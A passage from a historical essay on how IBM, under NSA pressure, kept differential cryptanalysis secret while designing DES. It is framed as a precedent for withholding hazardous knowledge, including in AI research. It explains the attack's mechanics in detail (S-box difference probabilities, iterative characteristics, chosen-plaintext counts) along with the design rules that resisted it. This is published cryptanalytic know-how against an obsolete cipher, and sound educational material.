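# IBM, the NSA and the secret of differential cryptanalysis as a precedent for withholding hazardous knowledge

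## What did IBM and the NSA keep secret, and how do we know?

A team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of encrypting computer data, in the early 1970s, and the US government adopted it as a federal standard in 1977. By 1974 the team knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and had hardened DES against it. The cipher was published in full, but IBM kept the attack and the reasons for the design secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two cryptographers in Israel, discovered the attack independently and published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the DES designers, explained IBM's silence in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

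The DES case is a precedent for dealing with information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information. People who discover something hazardous, in cryptography then or in AI research now, have to choose between publishing and withholding it. But the evidence about DES is uneven, because much of it is what participants recalled decades later, and they disagree about how far the NSA shaped the cipher.

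### Ciphers, keys and S-boxes

A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. Anyone who holds the key can reverse the process. Designers of commercial ciphers assume that an attacker knows the whole method and lacks only the key, because the method is built into equipment that many customers buy.

DES is a block cipher, meaning it encrypts data in blocks of fixed size, in this case 64 bits. An attacker can always try every possible key until one works, which cryptographers call brute force, and a well-designed cipher allows no faster attack. DES has a 56-bit key, so there are about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys to try, and each further bit would double that number.

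DES scrambles each block in sixteen rounds. In each round it combines half of the block with some of the key bits and passes the result through eight S-boxes, lookup tables that each turn six input bits into four output bits. It then shuffles the output and adds it to the other half of the block. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of the cipher. If each of their output bits were a plain sum of input bits, Coppersmith explains, the same would be true of DES as a whole and breaking it would be trivial. Anyone could read the tables' 512 entries in the published standard, but outsiders had no explanation of why the designers had chosen them.

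Differential cryptanalysis requires far more access than attacks that need only intercepted ciphertext. It uses chosen plaintext, meaning messages that the attacker picks and gets encrypted under the unknown key, for instance by feeding them to a machine that holds the key. The attacker follows how the difference between two such messages passes through the cipher, and uses many pairs to recover the key. Inside IBM, the technique was called the T attack.

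### From cash machines to a federal standard

The project began when Lloyds Bank in London wanted to protect the messages that passed between its cash dispensers and a central computer. Without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could record the message that authorised a payment and send it again until the machine was empty. Horst Feistel, a researcher at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, had already devised a cipher called Lucifer. A product group in nearby Kingston, led by the engineer Walter Tuchman, worked to strengthen Lucifer and fit it onto a single chip, while the Yorktown mathematicians tried to break the group's designs.

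In 1973 IBM brought in James Simons, a mathematician who had worked on codes for an NSA contractor, to lead a concentrated attack of about seven weeks on its cipher Lucifer. According to his report, which the journalist Steven Levy quotes in *Crypto* (2001), Simons found no break but saw far too little evidence that Lucifer would hold out against professionals.

The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), meanwhile, wanted a single cipher for the government's sensitive but unclassified data. *Data Encryption Standard*, published by the bureau's successor, NIST, recounts the process. The bureau asked the NSA to help judge candidates. Its first call, published on 15 May 1973, produced none that met its criteria. A second call in August 1974 brought in IBM's revised Lucifer. On 17 March 1975 the bureau printed the complete algorithm in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and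 invited comments. Two public workshops followed, and DES became a standard in 1977.

One of the bureau's criteria was that the security of the standard rest on the key alone, so that every technical detail of the algorithm could be public. IBM therefore could not keep the S-boxes secret, though it could decline to explain them.

### The bargain with the NSA

Early in 1974, according to Levy, Tuchman's boss sent him to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, where an official proposed a deal. IBM would develop the cipher in secret, and the NSA would monitor the work and suggest changes. IBM would sell the cipher only as chips, not software, and only to countries and customers the agency approved. In return, the NSA's cryptanalysts would try to break the cipher, point out any weakness and vouch for the result.

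Tuchman urged his superiors to accept. He feared that someone would find a shortcut after banks had come to rely on the product, and no consultant could test it as well as the NSA could. IBM also could not easily refuse, because it needed export licences to sell the chip abroad.

Information flowed mostly in one direction, from IBM to the NSA. At several briefings, IBM staff presented their work to NSA staff, who were formally banned from discussing it with them. The NSA staff then met among themselves to decide whether IBM had come across anything sensitive. If it had, the agency told the company, which kept the matter quiet.

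In 1974 the Yorktown researchers realised that under certain conditions the T attack could reveal bits of their cipher's key, and the team redesigned the S-boxes until the attack gave almost no advantage. According to Levy, the NSA was dismayed that IBM had both the technique and a set of rules for defeating it, and it tightened its demands. "They said do it," Tuchman told Levy, so he stamped the documents confidential, numbered each one and locked them in safes.

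The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the Commissioner of Patents to block an application whose publication might harm national security, and the government used it to place one of Feistel's applications under a secrecy order. On 17 April 1974 an IBM patent attorney warned the Yorktown and Kingston teams that they could neither publish on the subject nor discuss it without the commissioner's written consent. The existence of the order was also secret. Anyone who breached it could face a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both. IBM could continue the work only because a special permit allowed it to share the material with the smallest necessary number of trusted staff.

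Alan Konheim, who was Feistel's manager and led the mathematical work on DES, remembers a milder episode. In *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*, he says the secrecy order was imposed on 17 October 1973 and lifted on 14 November. He also names a different patent application from the one in Levy's book. The patent Konheim names was issued in March 1974, a month before the attorney's memo, so there may well have been two orders. Konheim thought the order ludicrous because Feistel had already described his ideas in public, and an IBM lawyer suggested to him that the government might have wanted it for bargaining. Neither account describes an order that mentions the T attack. The threat of prison applied to the cipher in the patent application. As far as the evidence goes, IBM's agreement with the NSA and the classified status of its papers kept the attack itself secret.

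### Whose decision was it?

According to Coppersmith, the silence was kept because explaining the design of DES would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique that worked against many ciphers. He adds that disclosure would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. These reasons concern the national interest and have little to do with protecting DES, which IBM had already hardened against the technique.

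Coppersmith says much less about who chose secrecy. He writes that "after discussions with NSA, it was decided" and that "there was concern" about national security, without saying whose. Levy describes a demand that the NSA would not negotiate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's summary of an inquiry into DES, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), supports the view that the NSA took the initiative. It reports that critics at the second workshop complained that IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM answered that sensitive information had emerged when the NSA tested the algorithm, and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss it.

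IBM acknowledged in the 1970s that it was keeping something secret at the NSA's request, but it did not say what. The secret was confirmed to be differential cryptanalysis before Coppersmith's 1994 paper appeared. In the preface to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) note that Coppersmith had recently revealed that his team knew of the technique in 1974. IBM's journal received Coppersmith's manuscript in March 1993, more than a year before publishing it.

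It is harder to tell whether the NSA gave IBM an order or made a request that IBM could not realistically refuse, and the difference may have been small in practice. The agency had influence over the export licences and the approval of the standard. Konheim told Levy that there was no arguing with the NSA when it appealed to patriotism and national security.

### Who found the technique first?

Levy writes that the IBM researchers discovered the T attack without government help. In an email that Konheim cites, Tuchman also credited IBM's research division. Coppersmith writes that the team knew the technique well by 1974, but doesn't say how they came to know it. Two remarks from the 1970s add some doubt. According to NIST's record, Tuchman said at one of the workshops that he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement previously unknown to him. That could mean that the NSA had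 told him of it, or that Kingston had learned of it from Yorktown. IBM's reply about information that emerged during the NSA's tests can be read in the same two ways. Independent discovery at IBM is still the better-supported version, because people on the team affirmed it and no one who was there appears to have denied it.

Levy reports that the NSA already knew the attack and had classified it, but he hedges the claim with "apparently" and cites no document. In the late 1990s, Ian Farquhar, who worked at the security company RSA, asked an Australian intelligence officer when the allied agencies had discovered the technique. Farquhar (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, recalls that the officer believed the cryptographer Gus Simmons had publicly dated the NSA's knowledge of it to about 1965. Farquhar looked for such a statement by Simmons and found none.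 The date is hearsay at two removes, and Farquhar himself describes the officer as artful with words. A cryptographer whom Farquhar does not name told him that the NSA's term for the attack was "Directional Derivative".

Declassified records have not supplied the missing evidence. The NSA's history of the period, a formerly top-secret work by Thomas R. Johnson, covers the agency's dealings with IBM over DES but does not name differential cryptanalysis in that account. A more likely source is Glenn Stahly's internal study of the agency's mathematical codebreaking from 1937 to 1987. Schneier (2025), in *The NSA's "Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)"*, reports that the agency has released the study twice, with many passages blacked out both times.

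Coppersmith's remark about an American advantage does not show that the NSA knew of the attack before IBM's briefings, because the United States would have had that advantage even if the agency had first learned of the attack from IBM. The agency's alarm at the briefings fits prior knowledge somewhat better than it fits hearing of the attack for the first time. The NSA probably discovered the attack first, but nobody has yet shown this from a document.

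### The S-boxes and the shorter key

We have better evidence of what the NSA did to the cipher. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the agency had "convinced" IBM that a smaller key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. It found no tampering and credited IBM with the invention and all pertinent decisions. Tuchman insisted that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire", but Konheim once said that IBM had sent its S-boxes to Washington and received different ones back.

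Johnson, writing an NSA history in the 1990s for readers with security clearances, describes a closer partnership than the Senate committee did. He says the agency gave Tuchman a clearance and brought him in to work jointly on the cipher. Some in the agency opposed helping, because a good commercial cipher might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. The agency decided to help because it had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting information on a large scale from the telephone calls of American agencies and defence firms.

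The agency then considered how to limit the damage. According to Johnson, it hoped for a standard that would resist anything short of a massive brute-force attack, but that someone with very sophisticated and expensive means could still break. The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes while pressing the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. That made a brute-force search 256 times easier than it would have been with 64 bits, and a 48-bit key would have made it another 256 times easier.

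Tuchman had another explanation for the number. He told Levy that IBM's hardware rules reserved eight bits for error checking, a requirement he admitted was foolish. Konheim never believed this and assumed that the government had insisted. The NSA history deserves more weight here than Tuchman's recollection, because an agency historian had no obvious motive to invent pressure for a weaker key, and the Senate committee had reported much the same thing twenty years earlier. The historian's claim about the S-boxes is less reliable, because it makes the agency look good and he wrote it after Coppersmith's paper had made their strength public. That claim and Tuchman's denial could still both be true if the NSA advised and tested while IBM drew up the tables. Coppersmith, who mentions "technical advice" from the agency, describes roughly this division of labour.

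Coppersmith, too, had a stake in the account he gave. He had helped design the S-boxes, he acknowledged strong opinions about DES, and he wrote partly to refute the suspicion that the cipher contained a hidden weakness. But he set out the rules the team had followed in choosing the S-boxes, and anyone can check them against the tables the government printed in 1975.

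## How does the attack work, and how did DES resist it?

An attacker who knows a message and the full design of DES still cannot trace the message through the cipher, because unknown key bits enter the calculation at every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis avoids this problem by following the difference between two messages. IBM's design rules make it hard to predict that difference for many rounds in a row.

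### Cancelling the key

DES combines data with the key using an operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. For two messages a and b, a ⊕ b therefore has a 1 in every position where they differ, and cryptographers treat it as the difference between them.

Suppose that six bits of one message, a, and six bits of another, b, reach the same S-box in the same round. DES combines both with the same six key bits, k, so the inputs to the S-box are a ⊕ k and b ⊕ k. The attacker knows neither input. But the difference between them is

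(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b,

because the two copies of k cancel. The attacker knows exactly how the inputs differ without knowing anything about the key.

The difference between two messages is easy to follow through most of a DES round. When DES shuffles the bits of each message, it shuffles the difference in the same way, and when it combines two half-blocks, it combines their differences. Only the S-boxes introduce uncertainty, because the same input difference can lead to several output differences.

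### From differences to key bits

An S-box has 64 possible inputs, which form 32 pairs for any given difference. Coppersmith's example is the first S-box with the input difference 110100, meaning the first, second and fourth bits differ. If the 16 conceivable output differences were spread evenly, each would occur in two pairs. Instead, eight of them never occur, and 0010 occurs in 8 of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who predicts 0010 will be right a quarter of the time.

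This unevenness also reveals key bits. In an example from Biham and Shamir, the message bits bound for the first S-box are 000001 in one message and 110101 in the other, and the attacker knows that the outputs differ by 1101. Only eight of the 64 possible inputs are consistent with this. Each input combines the known message bits with six key bits, so each of the eight corresponds to one value of those key bits, which leaves eight candidates out of 64. Another pair of messages, with an output difference of 0011, gives a list of six candidates. Only 010111 and 100011 are on both lists, and the attacker can distinguish them using a pair with a different input difference.

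To do this in the last round, the attacker must know that round's output difference. The ciphertexts reveal the message bits that went into the last round, but DES has combined the round's output with an earlier half-block. The attacker must therefore predict how the two messages differ in that half-block by following the difference through almost the entire cipher.

The attacker builds the prediction round by round. At each active S-box, meaning one whose inputs differ between the two messages, the attacker picks a likely output difference and works out where it goes in the next round. An inactive S-box does not lower the probability of the prediction, because identical inputs always give identical outputs. The probability of the whole pattern is roughly the product of the probabilities at the active S-boxes, so the attacker wants as few active S-boxes as possible. Multiplying the probabilities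 assumes that the S-boxes behave independently, which is not quite true, but Coppersmith considers the error immaterial.

Most pairs of messages depart from the pattern at some point. Pairs that follow it always yield the correct value of the key bits, along with some wrong ones, while the others yield values more or less at random. In the original form of the attack, the attacker counts the values from many pairs and takes the most frequent one.

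### The best pattern against DES

The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found repeats every two rounds. DES splits the block into two halves and sends them through the S-boxes in alternate rounds. The attacker chooses two messages that are identical in one half and differ in the other half only in bits that feed the first three S-boxes.

When the identical halves go through, no S-box is active and the pattern holds with certainty. In the next round, the halves that differ go through and three S-boxes are active. The attacker needs each of the three to give the same output for both messages, despite the different inputs. Then the round adds no new difference, and the original pattern returns.

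The chance of matching outputs is 7/32 at the first S-box, where the input difference is 000011. It is 4/32 at the second, with 110010, and 5/32 at the third, with 101100. Together that makes

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234.

The probability falls quickly as the pattern repeats. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) describes an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in under two minutes. The attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, but slower for the full 16, which would have taken 2⁵⁸ steps.

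They got past this barrier with the method in Biham and Shamir (1993), *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*, which needs the pattern to hold for only thirteen rounds, from the second to the fourteenth. The attacker chooses messages in large batches, arranged so that some pairs in every batch have the right difference after the first round, whatever the key is. The last two rounds can be worked out from the ciphertexts. Three S-boxes are active in six of the thirteen rounds and none in the other seven, so the probability is

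(35/8192)⁶ ≈ 2⁻⁴⁷, or about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴.

The attacker should therefore expect to try about 2⁴⁷ pairs before one follows the pattern. Each chosen plaintext in a batch belongs to many pairs, so about 2⁴⁷ plaintexts are enough. The attacker can discard more than 99.9% of the ciphertexts immediately, because two ciphertexts from a pair that followed the pattern must match in 20 particular positions. Analysing the rest takes about as much work as 2³⁷ encryptions.

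The figure of 2⁴⁷ is a little too low for some keys. Neighbouring S-boxes share message bits, so the chance of passing an active round depends on the key. Knudsen, in *Iterative Characteristics of DES and s2-DES*, puts it at 1 in 146 if two particular key bits differ and 1 in 585 if they are equal. The attacker can partly compensate by using a second pattern with the odds reversed. Courtois (2005), in *The Best Differential Characteristics and Subtleties of the Biham-Shamir Attacks on DES*, calculates that breaking one typical fixed key takes about two and a half times as many messages as the usual estimate. The usual estimate is correct if the key changes often during the attack.

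### Is 2⁴⁷ really less than 2⁵⁶?

In theory, differential cryptanalysis breaks DES, because it needs 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts while brute force takes up to 2⁵⁶ trials, about 500 times as many. Coppersmith calls this comparison misleading because the two numbers count different things. An attacker using brute force runs the trial encryptions on their own computers and can add as many machines as they can afford. The victim's machine has to encrypt the chosen plaintexts, since only that machine holds the key.

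The chosen plaintexts needed for the attack amount to more than a million gigabytes. A device that encrypted a million blocks a second would take about four and a half years to process them, and its owner would have to let the attacker choose every block. In 1977, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips could search all the DES keys in about a day. An attacker with that kind of budget would have had little reason to use differential cryptanalysis.

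Biham and Shamir point out that an attacker can succeed without collecting all the data. The chance of success is proportional to the number of messages collected, and the attack still works if the victim changes keys during it. That could matter to a bank, because a thief needs only one valid key to forge a large transfer. But even 2⁴⁰ chosen messages, about nine thousand gigabytes, would give about a 1% chance of success. Coppersmith's judgement that the attack was infeasible in practice seems right, certainly for the equipment of the 1970s and 1980s.

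### How the rules make the attack expensive

The designers mainly aimed to force the attacker to activate many S-boxes. To see how they did it, it helps to know that each S-box in DES takes six message bits. It shares the first two with one neighbouring S-box and the last two with the other, while the middle two go to it alone.

Ideally, the attacker wants a single active S-box in every second round, with the same output for both messages. If its neighbours are inactive, the inputs to that S-box can differ only in the middle two bits. Rule S-3 in Coppersmith's list makes matching outputs impossible in this case, because it requires that when the first and last input bits are fixed, the 16 settings of the four bits between them give 16 different outputs.

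Rules S-4 and S-5 are stricter still, requiring the outputs to differ in at least two bits if the inputs differ in just one bit or in exactly the two middle bits. The permutation, the shuffling step after the S-boxes, then spreads these differences out. It sends two of an S-box's four output bits to middle positions in the next round and two to end positions, each shared by two S-boxes, so the four bits reach six different S-boxes. When only one S-box is active in a round, at least two others must therefore be active in the rounds before and after it. A further rule prevents any two S-boxes from feeding each other's middle bits, which excludes patterns with exactly one active S-box in every round.

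Two neighbouring active S-boxes cannot both give matching outputs either. Knudsen gives a short proof by checking the four possible differences in the two bits that the S-boxes share.

| Difference in the shared bits | Why the outputs cannot both match |
|---|---|
| 00 | Any active S-box has inputs that differ only in the middle bits, so S-4 or S-5 applies |
| 01 | The right-hand S-box has inputs with the same first and last bits, so S-3 applies |
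| 10 | The left-hand S-box has inputs with the same first and last bits, so S-3 applies |
| 11 | The right-hand S-box has an input difference that starts with 11 and ends with 00, which S-6 forbids from giving matching outputs |

The attacker therefore needs at least three neighbouring S-boxes. Under rule S-7, no more than 8 of the 32 pairs with a given input difference may share an output difference. This limits the probability to 1/4 for each active S-box and 1/64 for three.

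IBM's team knew that the attacker's best option was to have three active S-boxes in alternate rounds, so it added rule S-8 for this case alone. The rule required the designers to arrange the S-boxes so that the group of three most favourable to the attacker was as unlikely as possible to give matching outputs. They reduced the probability from the maximum of 1 in 64 to 1 in 234. Over six active rounds, that multiplies the work needed for the attack by more than 2,000.

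This pattern averages 1.5 active S-boxes per round. Coppersmith estimated that every other kind averages at least 1.6. Biham and Shamir believed they had found the best patterns but could not prove it. Knudsen came close to a proof, after showing that patterns repeating every three or four rounds do worse.

### What happens when someone changes the design

Biham and Shamir tested how much the details mattered by altering DES and attacking the result. These are some of the figures from their book, all for sixteen rounds:

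| Change to DES | Chosen plaintexts needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2⁴⁷ |
| Permutation removed | 2¹⁹ |
| S-boxes filled at random | 2²¹ |
| S-boxes in which all output differences are equally likely | 2²⁶ |
| One entry changed in one S-box | 2³³ |
| Same S-boxes in a different order | 2³⁸ |
| Random S-boxes that still obey S-3 | 2⁴⁴ to 2⁴⁸ |

The single changed entry reduces the work of the attack by a factor of about 16,000. Biham and Shamir set the third value in the first row of an S-box equal to the first value, which violates S-3. Two inputs that differ in one middle bit can now give the same output. This happens in only one of 32 pairs, but the attacker now needs just one active S-box in every second round. The resulting chance of 1 in 32 is much better than the original 1 in 234. Reordering the S-boxes also weakens DES, even if their contents stay the same. If the first, seventh and fourth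 S-boxes sit next to each other, the attacker's chance in each active round rises to 1 in 73. Both examples are particularly harmful, and other small changes might weaken DES less.

The last row of the table suggests that S-3 alone provided much of the resistance. Attacking DES with random S-boxes that obey S-3 usually takes between one-eighth and twice the effort of attacking the real DES. The remaining rules mainly protected the designers against an unlucky choice. The designers could not rely on S-3 alone, because IBM was producing one cipher for everyone and a weak set of S-boxes would have been in every chip.

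Even researchers who knew about the attack found it hard to improve on IBM's S-boxes. After Biham and Shamir published their first results, several researchers proposed S-boxes in which every output difference was equally likely, so that an attacker would have no likelier difference to exploit. But this allowed a single active S-box to give matching outputs with a probability of 1 in 16. The cryptographer Kwangjo Kim listed resistance to differential attacks among the criteria for his own replacement S-boxes, but Knudsen found that he could attack them using only two neighbouring S-boxes, with a probability of 1 in 51 per active round. He estimated that about 2³⁵ chosen plaintexts would break the cipher with Kim's S-boxes.

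### A defence that needed no explanation

DES users did not have to know any of this. The protection was built into the published S-box tables and permutation, so a bank that bought a DES chip got it automatically.

Outsiders could detect parts of the defence. Coppersmith writes that Hellman and several colleagues worked out some of the rules in 1976 by studying the tables. Biham and Shamir's 1990 report lists five rules that were already known, including S-4, S-5 and S-6. That list has no equivalent of S-7 or S-8, which come closest to describing the attack because they restrict how often an output difference can recur.

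IBM could therefore give its customers the defence without telling them about the attack. This worked as long as they used DES exactly as published. Anyone who altered the cipher could lose most of the protection without knowing it was there.

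## How long did the secret last, and what did it gain and cost?

The attack came to light through a cipher weaker than DES. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL, a block cipher meant to run fast on small processors. Its designers thought it better than DES in several respects, but the first version had only four rounds. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke it with between 100 and 10,000 chosen plaintexts. He compared the encryptions of related messages, and Coppersmith recognises some of the ideas of differential cryptanalysis in den Boer's work.

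Biham and Shamir began investigating the technique in the same year, and they credit FEAL with prompting the first version of their attack. At the Securicom conference in 1989, Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, breaking four-round FEAL with only 20 chosen plaintexts. Biham and Shamir's papers followed soon after.

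Some of the ideas appeared in print 14 years after 1974, and the full method appeared after 16 years. Biham and Shamir give 18 years, because the IBM team stayed silent until about 1992.

These figures measure public silence. No public record shows what foreign codebreakers knew, but some of them understood ciphers of this type. *A Cold War crypto history mystery* (ScienceBlogs, 2019) reports that in the early 1970s East German cryptographers had a method surprisingly similar to the American one, which they had either stolen or invented independently. This does not show that they knew the attack, but people who could build such a cipher had good reason to look for ways to break it.

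The secret lasted partly because few people were in a position to discover it. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that the National Bureau of Standards knew of fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the NSA in 1976. The field then grew around DES, and NIST notes that an astonishing share of the open literature of the 1970s and 1980s dealt with it. IBM's S-boxes probably helped hide the attack, because a technique that makes little headway against a cipher is hard to discover by studying that cipher. The cipher FEAL lacked this protection, and den Boer, Murphy, and Biham and Shamir all published attacks of this kind on it within about four years of its appearance.

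### Who gained from the silence?

DES users gained a great deal from IBM's S-boxes but very little from its silence about differential cryptanalysis. The attack needs so many chosen messages to break DES that publishing it in 1975 would hardly have endangered them. The silence mainly benefited the NSA, which could use the technique against ciphers whose designers had never heard of it.

No public evidence shows how often the agency did so, and there are reasons to doubt that the advantage was huge. The Weizmann Institute, where Shamir works, describes the technique as applicable primarily to block ciphers, and many machines of the period worked differently. According to Crypto Museum, an online collection of cipher equipment, several used shift registers, circuits that produce a long stream of bits to combine with the message. Brazil, Argentina, Libya and other countries outside NATO used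 one of these machines, the Gretag TC-803. Differential methods can be extended to stream ciphers, but stream ciphers were not their natural target.

An eavesdropper also rarely gets to choose what a foreign government encrypts. The attack can work with messages that the attacker merely knows, but it needs far more of them. Biham and Shamir could break eight-round FEAL with about 128 chosen plaintexts but needed about 2³⁶ known ones, or roughly 550 gigabytes of traffic whose contents the attacker already has. The NSA may have had better versions of the attack, and it could also use the technique to strengthen its own ciphers.

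The NSA was at least 16 years ahead of the public on this one technique, since IBM had briefed the agency by 1974. Its general lead is harder to judge. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer whose post began the 2008 discussion that Farquhar joined, found the evidence mixed. He thought the strength of DES suggested that the agency had remarkably sophisticated tools. So did the strength of Skipjack, an NSA cipher that had withstood newer attacks by a narrow but apparently solid margin. But the agency had also made mistakes in the first version of its SHA algorithm and in the protocol for its Clipper encryption chip.

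Blaze also pointed to an internal NSA paper from 1989, which includes an imaginary debate about sharing code-breaking technology with other countries. Both sides accept that public expertise is growing quickly. The opponent of sharing argues less from the NSA's better mathematics than from the gap between what outsiders know in theory and what they deploy.

The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 are consistent with this. They show the NSA tapping the links between Google's data centres and tampering with hardware on its way to buyers, but they have revealed no secret technique comparable to differential cryptanalysis. They describe the agency decades after DES, though, so they are weak evidence about its lead in the 1970s.

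### Ciphers designed in ignorance

Civilian designers built ciphers throughout the 1980s without knowing about the most powerful attack on them. Biham and Shamir then used it against one design after another. Some of these designs were hash functions, which reduce a message of any length to a short value and are secure only if nobody can find two messages with the same value.

| Design | What it was | What the attack achieved |
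|---|---|---|
| FEAL-8 | NTT's eight-round replacement for the first FEAL | Broken with about 128 chosen plaintexts |
| FEAL-N | A later FEAL with an adjustable number of rounds | Broken faster than by brute force for up to 31 rounds |
| GDES | A variant of DES meant to be faster | Broken with six chosen plaintexts in under 0.2 seconds |
| Khafre, 16 rounds | A fast software cipher by Ralph Merkle | Broken with about 1,500 chosen plaintexts in about an hour |
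| LOKI | A 16-round cipher similar to DES | Weakened: up to 11 rounds broken faster than by brute force |
| REDOC-II | A ten-round cipher from the company Cryptech | Weakened: one round broken with about 2,300 chosen plaintexts |
| Snefru, two passes | A hash function by Merkle | Messages with equal values found within three minutes |

NTT designed FEAL without knowing about differential cryptanalysis and gave the cipher no specific defence against it. After den Boer broke the four-round version, NTT doubled the number of rounds to eight. When that version was broken too, NTT let users choose the number themselves. Meanwhile, people at IBM and the NSA knew the underlying problem but could not disclose it.

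The harm this did depends on whether anyone relied on these ciphers. Biham and Shamir call DES widely used but introduce most of the others as proposals. Cryptech was still offering prizes for attacks on REDOC-II, and in March 1990 Merkle offered $1,000 to the first person to break two-pass Snefru. FEAL, which a telephone company backed, was the most likely to have protected real traffic. For the rest, the main loss was probably wasted design work, and anyone who wanted a safe cipher could use DES.

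A defender of the secrecy could even deny, consistently, that FEAL's weakness was a harm, but only by considering the interests of American codebreakers alone. Coppersmith said the silence was meant to preserve an American advantage over other countries, and a breakable Japanese cipher gave the United States one. But American firms also bought and designed ciphers, and they were no better informed than NTT.

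### Suspicion of a back door

Secrecy about the S-boxes also led people to suspect a back door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages without the key. At the second public workshop on DES, in September 1976, Tuchman explained that some of IBM's design rules had turned out to match classified ones. The NSA had also asked the company not to describe any attack it had tried.

Because they didn't know the reasons for the design, some critics asked for the wrong remedy. Neil Sloane of Bell Labs wanted randomly generated S-boxes, and the historian David Kahn asked, "Why not pick the S-boxes out of a hat?" Random S-boxes would have made DES far easier to break by differential cryptanalysis. Tuchman could only reply that IBM's method produced a stronger algorithm, which was true but which outsiders could not check. Robert Morris, also of Bell Labs, agreed with him that well-designed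 S-boxes should be better than random ones, but was shocked that IBM would not discuss them.

Hellman had come to the workshop with a study that he, Diffie, Merkle and four others had finished at Stanford less than two weeks earlier. They had reconstructed several of IBM's rules from the published tables. They had also noticed that flipping every bit of the message and the key flips every bit of the ciphertext. With a suitable pair of messages, an attacker can therefore test two keys with one encryption, which halves the work of a brute-force search. They could show that the S-boxes had a deliberate structure, but not what it was for.

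Merkle's later work suggests how much that missing explanation mattered. He had helped recover rules that protected DES against differential cryptanalysis, but more than a decade later he designed Khafre and Snefru, which it broke.

Schneier (1996) reports in *Applied Cryptography* that teams at Bell Labs and at Lexar, a company that planned to use DES for money transfers, also found no weakness but did find features they could not explain. The Bell Labs team warned that the S-boxes might contain back doors. John Scantlin of Lexar told the workshop that his company understood how the algorithm worked but not why, and that further analysis had only made the company more uneasy.

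The NSA answered some of this in June 1977, when it sent the bureau comments on Lexar's report, which Branstad and colleagues printed. The agency confirmed that several of the patterns Lexar had found were design criteria, including the rules that Coppersmith later listed as S-4 and S-5. It described many of the others as interesting structure in which nobody had discovered a weakness. Some of the design criteria were now public and officially confirmed, but the attack stayed hidden for another decade.

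The suspicion reached Congress, where the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated it in 1978, but it did not stop DES. Most people at the workshop accepted that the structure was there to strengthen the cipher, and the consensus favoured adoption. Even Hellman said he was prepared to agree that DES was probably the best standard available at the time. DES became the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world. The distrust may have done some good by giving researchers a reason to study it.

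Still, the critics had reason to be suspicious. The NSA had pressed for a shorter key, so outsiders were given a true reassurance about the S-boxes and a misleading one about the key, and could not tell which was true. NIST learned from the episode and held an open competition to choose a successor to DES in the late 1990s, a process it said "virtually precludes suspicion of secret trap doors".

### The rule that IBM missed

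A closed team has fewer people to notice its oversights. IBM's rule S-2 required that no single output bit of an S-box come close to being a sum of input bits, but it did not cover sums of several output bits. In the fifth S-box, the sum of all four output bits equals the second input bit for only 12 of the 64 inputs, while in an ideal S-box it would do so for 32. An attacker who guesses that they differ will be right more than 80% of the time.

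In the early 1990s the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed an attack called linear cryptanalysis that uses regularities of this kind. The attacker links these regularities from round to round into an equation that connects some bits of the message, the ciphertext and the key. The equation holds slightly more or less than half the time, and with enough messages the attacker can use this bias to learn information about the key.

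Coppersmith estimated that linear cryptanalysis needs about 10¹⁴ characters of text, compared with 10¹⁵ for differential cryptanalysis. The attacker also only has to know the messages, which is much easier than choosing them. Coppersmith conceded that DES would have resisted linear cryptanalysis better if IBM had extended S-2 to every combination of output bits, but as far as he recalled, IBM had not done so.

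Openness might have supplied the missing rule. Lexar came close to it in 1976, when it observed that sums of output bits equal to sums of input bits could lead to an attack if the rest of the cipher were arranged suitably. The NSA replied that the designers had chosen the routing of bits between S-boxes to prevent this. Lexar was considering exact equalities, though, and Matsui's attack needed only a statistical tendency for such sums to agree or disagree. If IBM had published S-2, a reader might well have asked why it covered only single output bits.

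The later history makes a quick discovery seem unlikely, however. According to *Analysis*, a chapter on cryptanalysis from the University of Mainz, Shamir pointed out biased sums in the S-boxes in 1985. Matsui turned the observation into a systematic attack seven years later. To improve DES, someone in a field of fewer than 50 people would have had to see the danger in under two years, between the cipher's publication in March 1975 and its issue as a standard in January 1977. Openness would probably have come too late for DES, though it might have helped the designers of later ciphers. The omission did little damage in any case, because Coppersmith considered linear cryptanalysis much harder in practice than brute force.

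### Other attempts to hold back cryptography

Two years after objecting to IBM's silence, Morris agreed to keep one of his own results secret. He and his Bell Labs colleague Dennis Ritchie had worked with the statistician James Reeds on a ciphertext-only attack against the M-209, an old American field cipher machine. Ritchie recalls in *Dabbling in the Cryptographic World* that their program produced readable English from about half of messages longer than 2,000 characters and most of those longer than 2,500. In 1978 they submitted a paper to the journal *Cryptologia* and sent it to the NSA, asking whether the agency would prefer that they not publish.

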